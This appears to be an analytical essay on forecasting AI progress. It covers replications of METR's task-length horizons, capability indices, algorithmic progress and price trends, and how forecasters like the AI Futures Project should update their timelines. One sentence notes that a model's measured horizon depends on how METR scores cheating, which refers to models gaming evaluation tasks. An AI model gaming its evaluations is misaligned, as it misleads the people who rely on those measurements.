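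Project Euler is a website of maths problems that people usually solve by writing a program. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, David Holmes and Johannes Schmitt fitted METR's curve to 3,840 attempts at 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. The longest 50% horizons were 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The best horizon doubled about every 75 days.

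This result is much closer to a replication than the MIT survey. The answers are numbers that a script can check, and success falls clearly as human time rises. The growth rate is near the fast end of what METR found for maths and programming. Opus 4.6's horizon is 3.5 times shorter than on METR's tasks, but the human times come from unusually fast people. Holmes and Schmitt use the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers on a site that attracts strong ones. They chose the fastest because the clock starts when a problem appears, and many later solvers may have started late.

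The 75-day doubling time is based on seven models released within a year. Using only the first and last models gives 62 days. Only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the best models' horizons, and the 90% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

The models also weren't all tested on the same problems. To save money, the organisers stopped testing a model on new problems once its developer had released a successor, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests end at problem 970 while GPT-5.4's continue to 992. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before any of the 50 problems were published, but most of them were already public when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. If later models were trained on solutions to these problems, the trend is too steep.

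Scaffolds, programs that let a model retry and break problems down, were also associated with longer horizons. GPT-5's horizon was 34 minutes without one and 86 minutes with one, a difference equal to more than three months of progress at 75 days per doubling. For Grok 4 Fast, the difference equals six months. Holmes and Schmitt warn that these comparisons aren't controlled, since the numbers of attempts and other details also differed.

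They tested a further claim that matters for long horizons. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that a machine's effort grows faster than a person's as problems get harder, in which case each extra hour of horizon would cost more than the last. They fitted

machine effort = a × (human time)^b

with effort measured as the text a model generates per correct answer. Gowers's suggestion requires b to be above 1. It was below 1 in 20 of 25 cases, and 0.64 for GPT-5.4, so a problem that takes people ten times as long cost that model only 4.4 times as much text. The fit includes only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so it can't show what happens at the edge of a model's ability, where Gowers's suggestion matters most.

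### Does a longer horizon measure more capability?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis disputes an assumption forecasters make when they compare growth rates across kinds of work, that a doubling means something similar in each. Calling progress exponential, or one model a bigger leap than another, requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees of temperature, and test scores rarely provide one. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

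Lewis argues that METR's horizons are close to a relabelled test score, even though minutes have a true zero and two hours is twice as long as one. Each additional 6% of the suite that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon, so the same results form a fairly straight line when plotted as scores and an exponential curve when plotted as minutes.

He suggests that minutes behave this way because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. An adult can answer a times-table question in a second or two but might need weeks with textbooks to answer one maths PhD exam question. Research on human test-takers commonly models completion times this way. The exponential on METR's chart could then come from how human completion times grow with difficulty, while AI improves at a roughly steady rate.

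Taking minutes as a direct measure of capability also has the odd consequence that Opus 4.6, an update released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, would be a greater advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes after METR's correction, and Opus 4.6 has 719, an increase of 426 minutes.

The best reply is that a forecast doesn't need a scale of capability. Kwa argues that the important results are the slope of the long-run trend and the date at which it reaches a working month. Stretching the vertical axis doesn't change the date when a model first completes half of all month-long tasks, as long as the models stay in the same order. Forecasting that date by extending a straight line assumes that the trend stays straight on a log scale, but results from later models can test this. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* takes a similar position, accepting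 scores for ranking models and marking milestones but not for judging whether progress is slowing.

Lewis anticipates this reply in a footnote. He argues that choosing a threshold doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to show that crossing it matters. He is right, and the MIT curve that passes 167 hours in 2024 is a good example. His objection doesn't affect METR's doubling time for METR's own tasks, but it does undermine the inference from "horizons double every four months in both fields" to "AI is improving equally fast in both fields."

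Lewis also suspects that the speed-up in 2024 comes from how METR joined two sets of tasks, SWAA and HCAST. SWAA tasks are single steps, while HCAST tasks are more like chains of steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success on a chain of 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement would then look slow while models work through SWAA and fast once they reach HCAST. The nearly flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could have a similar effect.

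This is plausible, but it can't explain all of the speed-up. METR's first estimate used no SWAA tasks and already showed faster growth in 2024, so the join can't have caused that growth, although with only nine models, chance could have. A better test would be to fit the current data with HCAST tasks alone and check whether the speed-up gets smaller.

### When a different result counts against METR

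METR measured its growth rate on self-contained software and research tasks. A study that could contradict it would need similar tasks, people with comparable skill and familiarity with the tasks, models from the same years with enough tokens, and a success rate that falls steeply enough with task length to give a meaningful horizon. METR's result would fail to replicate if the doubling time in such a study differed from METR's by more than the uncertainty in both studies, including the uncertainty in the human times. Project Euler and LiveCodeBench come closest to meeting these conditions, and the results on both are consistent with METR's.

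A real difference between kinds of work should appear when the same models attempt both, and it should remain under any reasonable change to the human times. Computer use meets this standard for the level of horizons in early 2025, but not yet for the growth rate, because of the borrowed slope. Self-driving is harder to classify. Its doubling time is five times as long as software's, but METR used a different method there and followed one company's product, whereas the software trend takes the best model from any developer. The slow growth may well be real, but it doesn't show that the models in METR's other comparisons would improve slowly at driving.

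A matching doubling time needs the same scrutiny, because two studies can agree on the ratio of s and g, the slope and the yearly gain in log-odds, without agreeing on either value. Any study that reports a doubling time should therefore give both. For the MIT survey, a useful next step would be to time professionals on a few hundred of its tasks and give models files, tools and several hours to do the same tasks. If the curve became as steep as METR's, the original format had made it flat. If it stayed flat, then much office work does differ from programming, and forecasters should track success rates for that work instead of horizons.

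## Checks on other capability trends: indices, algorithmic progress and prices

Every time horizon depends on how long tasks take humans, so errors in those times could in principle explain the speed-up of 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched in 2025, instead combines a model's scores on dozens of ordinary benchmarks into a single number, and it also rises faster from 2024 onwards.

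### How the index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark can rank both the models of 2023 and those of 2026, so the index links benchmarks through the models that took several of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score a model should get:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function again. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once. It doesn't use release dates or computing power figures, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise steadily.

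A benchmark's slope determines how many points of capability a given rise in score represents. In one of Epoch AI's examples, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) are equally difficult. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

The scores don't determine the units of C and D, because doubling every C and D and halving every α would leave the predictions the same. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

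### Faster growth from 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new high on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, when growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. That is 85% faster, though the headline figure is 90%. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

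A bend of this size is only moderate evidence of acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ran a similar test on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and the test still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each series and checked how well they predicted the next six months. Moss's comparison of METR trends did not include a test of this kind. For the index, METR's log horizons and a new index of maths benchmarks, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted worse than curves with a speed-up. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Several accelerating curves did about as well, so the test confirms a speed-up but doesn't show its shape.

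These three results overlap. The maths index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME, all of which also feed into the ECI. The three series also mostly cover maths and programming, where a program can check the answers and companies can easily train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no speed-up on a fourth measure, based on WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a format that companies haven't focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change of pace.

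Newer data suggest that reasoning models could explain the bend in April 2024, even though the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out five months later. In September 2026 Epoch AI put growth at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best non-reasoning ones. The reasoning line was almost 5 points above the other on the day o1-preview came out, and the two lines meet in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start rising faster early to reach the higher points, so a sudden jump in September 2024 could produce an estimated bend that spring.

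Since that jump, the best scores have followed a straight line. This fits a single change of pace better than continued acceleration, although the line covers only 13 models and 21 months.

### Index points and horizon doublings

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on the index roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 8.3 points a year is a doubling about every seven months and 15.5 points a year is one about every four, close to METR's own figures. But this isn't independent confirmation of those figures, because the conversion comes from comparing the index with METR's horizons.

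The number of index points per doubling also changes when METR revises its tasks. GPT-5 scores about 24 points more than the first GPT-4 on the index. The gap in their time horizons is 4.7 doublings on METR's original suite, or about 5 points per doubling, and 5.9 doublings on TH1.1, or about 4 points per doubling. The same index growth of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling every 130 days with the old suite and every 104 days with the new one.

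Individual models can be much further off. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both score 150, but on the original suite Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's. A likely reason is that METR's tasks reward coding skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that Claude models tend to do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that uses images.

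Comparing how much each series sped up is safer, because the units cancel out. Using Epoch AI's method, the estimated speedup is 40% for METR's horizons after October 2024, compared with 85% for the index. Both series sped up in the same year, and the 40% falls within the interval for the index's speedup.

The current index is no longer a fully separate check on METR's results, because it now includes them. By September 2026, METR Time Horizons was one of the 59 benchmarks listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI had earlier said, in the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that the index didn't include METR's benchmarks but might add them, and the 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* don't include them either. The overlap is probably small. The index accepts only scores between 0 and 1, so the input is presumably the share of METR's tasks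 a model completes, which doesn't depend on how long people took to complete them.

Gregory Lewis raises a different doubt, that the speed-up in both series may come from a shared flaw in measurement. People design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the available tests change as the models do. The index also takes each model's best score across settings such as thinking effort, so some of its rise may reflect models using more compute on each question. I think the index makes it hard to attribute the whole 2024 speed-up to METR's human times. But it doesn't rule out a speed-up limited to the kinds of problems that companies train on and benchmark makers like to score.

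### How fast is algorithmic progress?

AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because they use it more efficiently. Researchers measure these efficiency gains, called algorithmic progress, by how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. A threefold fall means that this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did.

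*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell threefold per year. Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the yearly fall at sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, puts it at 16- to 60-fold. Over two years, a threefold yearly fall would cut the compute needed by a factor of 9, and a 60-fold yearly fall would cut it by a factor of 3,600.

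| Estimate | Models | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training only | error in predicting text | about 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | up to 2025 | combined benchmark scores | 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, including post-training | capability level | 16–60× |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues start from a formula that DeepMind's Chinchilla study published in 2022:

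L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is now the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. To represent better methods, they multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year, as if newer models had more parameters and training text than they really do.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead relates capability C to training compute F:

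C = k log F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Its authors estimated k from three families of Llama models from Meta, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold fall, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a 20-fold fall. The authors don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. Including the uncertainty in each family's estimate, the range across the three families is 1 to 50.

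MIRI's figure measures "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers learn to match a capability level that others have already reached. The analysis fits a line through the models that needed the least training compute at their release.

The threefold and the 16- to 60-fold estimates measure different things. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, can raise benchmark scores a great deal, and an analysis of pre-training leaves that gain out. The estimates also cover different periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and MIRI are closer to measuring the same thing, so their disagreement is real, though the paper's range of 1 to 50 covers most of MIRI's. When *A Rosetta Stone* tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, which is closer to MIRI's approach, its estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

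MIRI's figure may be too high because companies may tune later models more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also do more of their computing when they answer, so one that matches an older model with less training compute may cost more to use. An analysis of training compute alone misses that added cost. However, the estimate doesn't seem to depend on a few disputed models. According to a defence of it in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, capability levels without those models still give 16- to 26-fold falls.

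Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that the answer depends on the target chosen. Early models can reach an easy target just by using more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so better methods seem to explain nearly everything.

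Close agreement can mislead here as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures of 3 to 4 times a year, but they are not three measurements of the same quantity. One is Epoch AI's estimate for training, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of using models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

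This uncertainty matters for horizons if growth in computing power slows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that capability now rises by 0.55 units a year and would rise by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if compute were held fixed. Under the paper's conversion to METR's horizons, the current rate means that horizons double every four months. At 0.3 units a year, the doubling time would be between seven and eight months, and the full range gives 4.5 to 22 months.

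### How fast are prices falling?

Estimates of price trends look just as contradictory. Epoch AI has reported that the price per token at a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Part of the difference may come from the unit. If the price of a token falls 50-fold but a newer model writes five times as many tokens to reach the same answer, the cost of that answer falls only tenfold. The level of performance also matters. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell almost 32-fold a year for stronger models and only 1.7-fold for the weakest, so two studies with different mixes of models can report very different averages without either being wrong.

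Gundlach and colleagues had so little data on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug fixes closest to METR's software tasks, that their interval includes no progress. They also found that some of the apparent progress on benchmarks comes from using more expensive models. METR doesn't adjust its horizons for price, so some of their growth could have the same cause.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of tokens it writes on a fixed set of tests, then using a regression to adjust for differences in quality between models. From April 2025, the pooled index rises by 0.31 a year. A series for March to July 2026 falls at a yearly rate of 0.58. Both figures appear to be on a log scale, so they would be a yearly increase of 36% and a yearly decrease of 44%.

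Both intervals include zero, so the change of sign isn't evidence that prices rose and then fell. The interval for the pooled index runs from a fall of 46% to a more than fourfold rise. For two-thirds of the observations, Zhu also had to apply token counts measured later to earlier months.

This result doesn't conflict with the fivefold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues reported, although a fall that steep lies outside the interval. Zhu's per-task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest for their quality. Someone who wants a fixed level of performance can switch to those models as they appear, so an index that omits most of them will miss much of the saving. *The Price of Intelligence* acknowledges that its per-task series can't test the decline among the cheapest models.

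### What happened with Chinchilla

Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish more data on prices and resources. The Chinchilla study, the source of the formula for L above, shows how much trouble missing data can cause. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used it in 2022 to work out how developers should divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. If compute is proportional to N × D, the formula implies that the best model size grows as

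N ∝ (compute)^a, with a = β/(α + β)

With a at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute should go to a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text.

The study estimated this relationship in three ways, and the third, which fitted the formula directly, disagreed with the other two. DeepMind hadn't released its training results as a table, so *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the study's plots and refitted the formula. The published values didn't fit the reconstructed data, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have needed more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the published intervals were at least 35 times too narrow.

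Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problems to two mistakes. The fitting program had stopped too early because of a badly chosen scale, and the main text gave rounded values that biased the formula's predictions. With both corrected, the third method agreed with the other two.

Later work supports both the correction and the original advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds up under various changes to the analysis. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used software to read 115 training runs from one figure and again found a ≈ 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with the 0.001 DeepMind had reported.

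The central result held up, though it was less precise than reported. Checking only whether a was about 0.5 would not have revealed the error, which went uncorrected for two years. Four years after the study, that figure was still the only public record of its runs, and it can't show any runs that the researchers left out.

METR's mistake with the penalty on steep curves was also in the fitting step. Anyone could refit METR's horizons from a downloadable table of attempts, without having to read data points off a chart.

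## How a replication should change confidence in a forecast

If a model's horizon is h and keeps doubling every d days, the wait until it reaches a target length T is

time to reach T = d × log₂(T/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and d is the time each one takes. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours when Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. The table shows the wait under each of METR's three doubling times, and the later date if the true horizon was only 6 hours.

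| Doubling time | Wait from 12 hours | One-month horizon | If the true horizon was 6 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | about 340 days | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| 131 days | about 500 days | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| 196 days | about 750 days | February 2028 | September 2028 |

Halving the estimate of the current horizon adds one doubling, so it delays the forecast date by one doubling time, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time changes the length of every remaining doubling, so it matters more for distant targets. Changing the doubling time from 89 to 196 days delays a one-month horizon by 13 months and a one-year horizon (about 2,000 working hours, or 7.4 doublings away) by 26. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months at 131 days each, for either target. A better measurement of the current horizon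 would therefore improve a forecast of month-long tasks at least as much as a better measurement of the doubling time, but for year-long tasks the doubling time matters more.

The choice of starting model can also shift a forecast by about a year. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from o1 and forecast a one-month horizon in mid-2029. Starting from Opus 4.6 with the same doubling time moves the date to May 2028. Opus 4.6 was well above the earlier trend line, and if some of that gap was luck, May 2028 is too early.

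### What an agreeing study is worth

Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether METR's growth rate is general, meaning that it holds for self-contained software tasks of all kinds, or peculiar to METR's suite. Then another study finds about the same rate. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the rate is general:

new odds = old odds × P(agreement if general) / P(agreement if peculiar)

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, their ratio is 2, so the odds double and a forecaster who started at 50% moves to 67%. The probabilities and correlations here and below are illustrative, not measured.

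The second study might instead reuse METR's human times. If those times are too long for the longest tasks, both studies will overstate growth in the same way and agree on a wrong rate. This possibility might raise the probability of agreement when the rate is wrong from 0.4 to 0.7. The likelihood ratio would then drop to 1.14, and agreement would raise the forecaster's confidence only from 50% to 53%. Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Refitting METR's data can't answer this objection because every refit uses times from the same group.

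A loose definition of agreement also makes a successful replication weaker evidence for the forecast. If any doubling time between three and eight months counts as a match, even a study with entirely new tasks could easily match by chance. Researchers should therefore decide what counts as agreement before they see the result.

Confirming a trend can also make an early date less likely, because it is evidence against faster trends as well as slower ones. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt weighed both effects on the chance of full automation of AI research by 2033. The year's results gave some reason to trust an extrapolation of METR's trend, which raised that chance. But progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast, which lowered it, and ryan_greenblatt considered the downward updates, including this one, at least as important as the upward ones.

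### Counting studies that share errors

When several studies agree, a forecaster can multiply the odds once for each study only if the studies' errors are independent. In that case, four studies that each double the odds would multiply them by 16, raising the forecaster's confidence from 50% to 94%.

If n equally precise studies have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one study. The same precision would come from this number of independent studies:

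effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 4 and r = 0.6, the four studies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If each study's doubling time has a typical error of 30 days, averaging these four reduces the error to 25 days, compared with 15 days if they were independent. As a rough guide, the odds then rise by a factor of 2^1.4, or about 2.7, which raises the forecaster's confidence from 50% to 73%.

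More studies of the same kind add little. A fifth study raises the effective number from 1.43 to 1.47, and even a thousand would leave it below 1/r, or 1.67. A study with entirely separate errors raises it by 1, so one new task suite with its own human times can raise it more than any number of refits.

### Which confirmations are independent

Five estimates of the recent doubling time available in 2026 are close to four months, but all of them depend mainly on METR's measurements, so they are not independent confirmations. METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. Moss also gets 4.3, AISI has published 4.2, and two forecasters at the AI Futures Project use 4 and 4.5.

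| Result | Doubling time | What is new | What it shares with METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's cybersecurity suite | 4.7 months | tasks, human times, attempts | method, most of the models |
| Lyptus's cybersecurity study | 5.7 months | tasks, human times, attempts | method, many of the models |
| Project Euler | 75 days | problems, human times, attempts | method, some of the models |
| METR's TH1.1 | 131 days | 73 of 228 tasks, new runs of 14 models | 102 unchanged tasks, timing conventions |
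| Moss's refit | 131 days | statistics | tasks, human times, attempts |
| AISI's reading of METR's chart | 4.2 months | start date, choice of models | the horizons themselves |
| Epoch AI's horizon page | METR's own | nothing | everything |

AISI's post gives two doubling times that are easy to confuse. The 4.7-month figure comes from AISI's own tasks and experts. AISI got the 4.2-month figure by fitting a line to METR's published 80% horizons, starting with o1-preview (including Claude Mythos Preview gives 4.0 months). Anyone who cites 4.2 months as AISI's measurement is counting METR's data twice. Epoch AI's page reproduces METR's data, so citing it as a separate measurement also counts that data twice.

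The top three rows are the valuable ones, but even they aren't fully independent of each other. Two of them cover cybersecurity, so anything unusual about that field would affect both. All three use tasks with definite answers, which AI companies can easily train on. They support the view that horizons on such tasks have recently been doubling every few months, but they are much weaker evidence for any exact doubling time. The table omits the MIT survey's figure of 2.7 months because the survey's success curve is too flat for that figure to count as agreement.

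Refits are more useful when the forecaster is asking a narrower question. Moss's result is a strong check of METR's arithmetic and makes it much less likely that the growth rate comes from a quirk of METR's fitting, but it is only a weak check of the tasks.

### When a study disagrees

Bayes' rule also applies to a failed replication. With the first pair of probabilities above, the chance of disagreement is 0.2 if the rate is general and 0.6 if it is peculiar to METR's suite, so a failure lowers a forecaster's confidence that the rate is general from 50% to 25%. If the study is so small that it would miss a general trend half the time, the 0.2 becomes 0.5 and confidence falls only to 45%.

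Before updating, a forecaster should find out why the replication's results differ from the original's. The cause may be a coding error, noise, a difference in the tasks, or a general claim that is false, and each bears on a different belief.

When a coding error is found, the forecast's inputs need to be corrected. METR found a mistake in its fit in March 2026, and fixing it lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. Forecasters could put the new values of h into the formula. The correction gave no evidence about whether the trend holds on other tasks, but it showed that mistakes of this size can go unnoticed for a year, which is a reason to widen the intervals a little.

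A disagreement that depends on one or two models is likely to be noise. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's standard horizon looks like a halt in progress, but it depends almost entirely on how METR scores cheating. A forecaster who expected continued growth should barely lower their confidence because of it.

Lyptus's long-run doubling time is 9.8 months, compared with about 6.4 for METR. Nobody has reported a coding error, and noise may explain part of the gap. But Lyptus's figure is nearly twice Peters's, probably in large part because the two studies measured human times on the short tasks differently. Lyptus's result is therefore better evidence about those times than about whether software and cybersecurity progress at different speeds. It should lower confidence in every long-run rate that starts with GPT-2, including METR's.

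Horizons for computer use were so far below those for software that noise or timing errors can't explain the gap. The gap shows that no single horizon applies to all work, but METR never claimed that one did. Forecasters should keep METR's growth rate for software, but push back by several doubling times the dates they forecast for jobs that depend on graphical interfaces.

### How the AI Futures Project responded

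The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, relies on METR's trend more openly than most forecasters do, and it explains its revisions. It forecasts the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It lists these main reasons:

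- The group switched to METR's TH1.1 horizons.
- It added data from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They gave three grounds: the TH1.1 trend was faster than the old one, new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and the group had looked again at the doubling times implied by existing data.
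- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The reasons overlap, because the switch to TH1.1 and the new models each appear twice, once as a separate reason and once as grounds for the shorter doubling time. This repetition is harmless in a list of explanations, as long as nobody counts it as extra evidence. The switch is the weakest reason, since METR's trend line got steeper mainly because two old versions of GPT-4 scored lower. The results for new models are better evidence, because they could have fallen below the fast trend but didn't.

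The formula roughly shows how much each change contributed. Late 2029 was about three and a half years away. Cutting every doubling from 5.5 months to 4 removes 27% of the wait, or nearly a year. Cutting the target from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. Together these account for Kokotajlo's whole shift, although his actual model is more complicated. About a third of the shift therefore came from a judgment about what the job requires, which repeating the horizon measurements cannot confirm or refute.

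The update also cites evidence from outside METR. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Events had moved at roughly 65% of the pace in AI 2027, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. Some company researchers whom the group respects also kept predicting that AI research would soon be automated. The group gives these predictions little weight, but argues on Bayesian grounds that they must count slightly in favor of an Automated Coder by 2029, because if nobody at the companies expected one by then, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

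Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts were still two years apart, even though they used the same measurements. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, the biggest difference outside the model was intuition. Kokotajlo feels that extrapolating from coding agents leads to 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will be slower.

#### The assumption that moves the date most

In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa warns that changing one parameter of the AI Futures model, the doubling difficulty growth factor, can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the task-length horizon is easier or harder than the last.

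To see why it matters so much, let each doubling take q times as long as the one before. The wait for n doublings is then

d × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, and reaching one working year would take 10.7 more doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and the doubling time stays constant, the wait is 43 months, until September 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (q = 0.9), the wait is 27 months, until May 2028. If each takes 5% more time than the last, the wait is 55 months, until September 2030. With q = 0.9, the wait for any horizon, however long, can't exceed 40 months.

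Horizon measurements can hardly distinguish these cases yet. After four doublings, the steady and accelerating trends differ by only about two months, or half a doubling, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. Replications can estimate d much more precisely than q, but q matters at least as much as d for distant targets.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows how quickly a forecaster can come to rely on such acceleration. Its author had expected a record horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, the author did not take it literally but raised the guess to over 100 hours. Starting from 12 hours, a 131-day doubling time gives only about 68 hours. The author expects more because long projects break down into shorter ones. If most year-long software projects are bundles of tasks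 lasting a few weeks, a model that reliably handles two weeks of work might manage a project of almost any size. The author doubts that this fully works, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

#### Later updates

By August the group relied less on horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how far growth will accelerate. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They now give uplift the most weight.

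Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident, but the methods are not fully independent. Each one estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder needs, and the same model then works out when companies will have it. An error in that second step moves all three dates together. The same person also chose the parameters for all three methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. If the correlation between methods is again 0.6, the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent methods.

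Comparing an old forecast with what happened tests it more directly than a replication does. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in.

The forecasts moved again in November, mainly because of a METR assessment rather than a horizon measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues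 (2026) calculate from this that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

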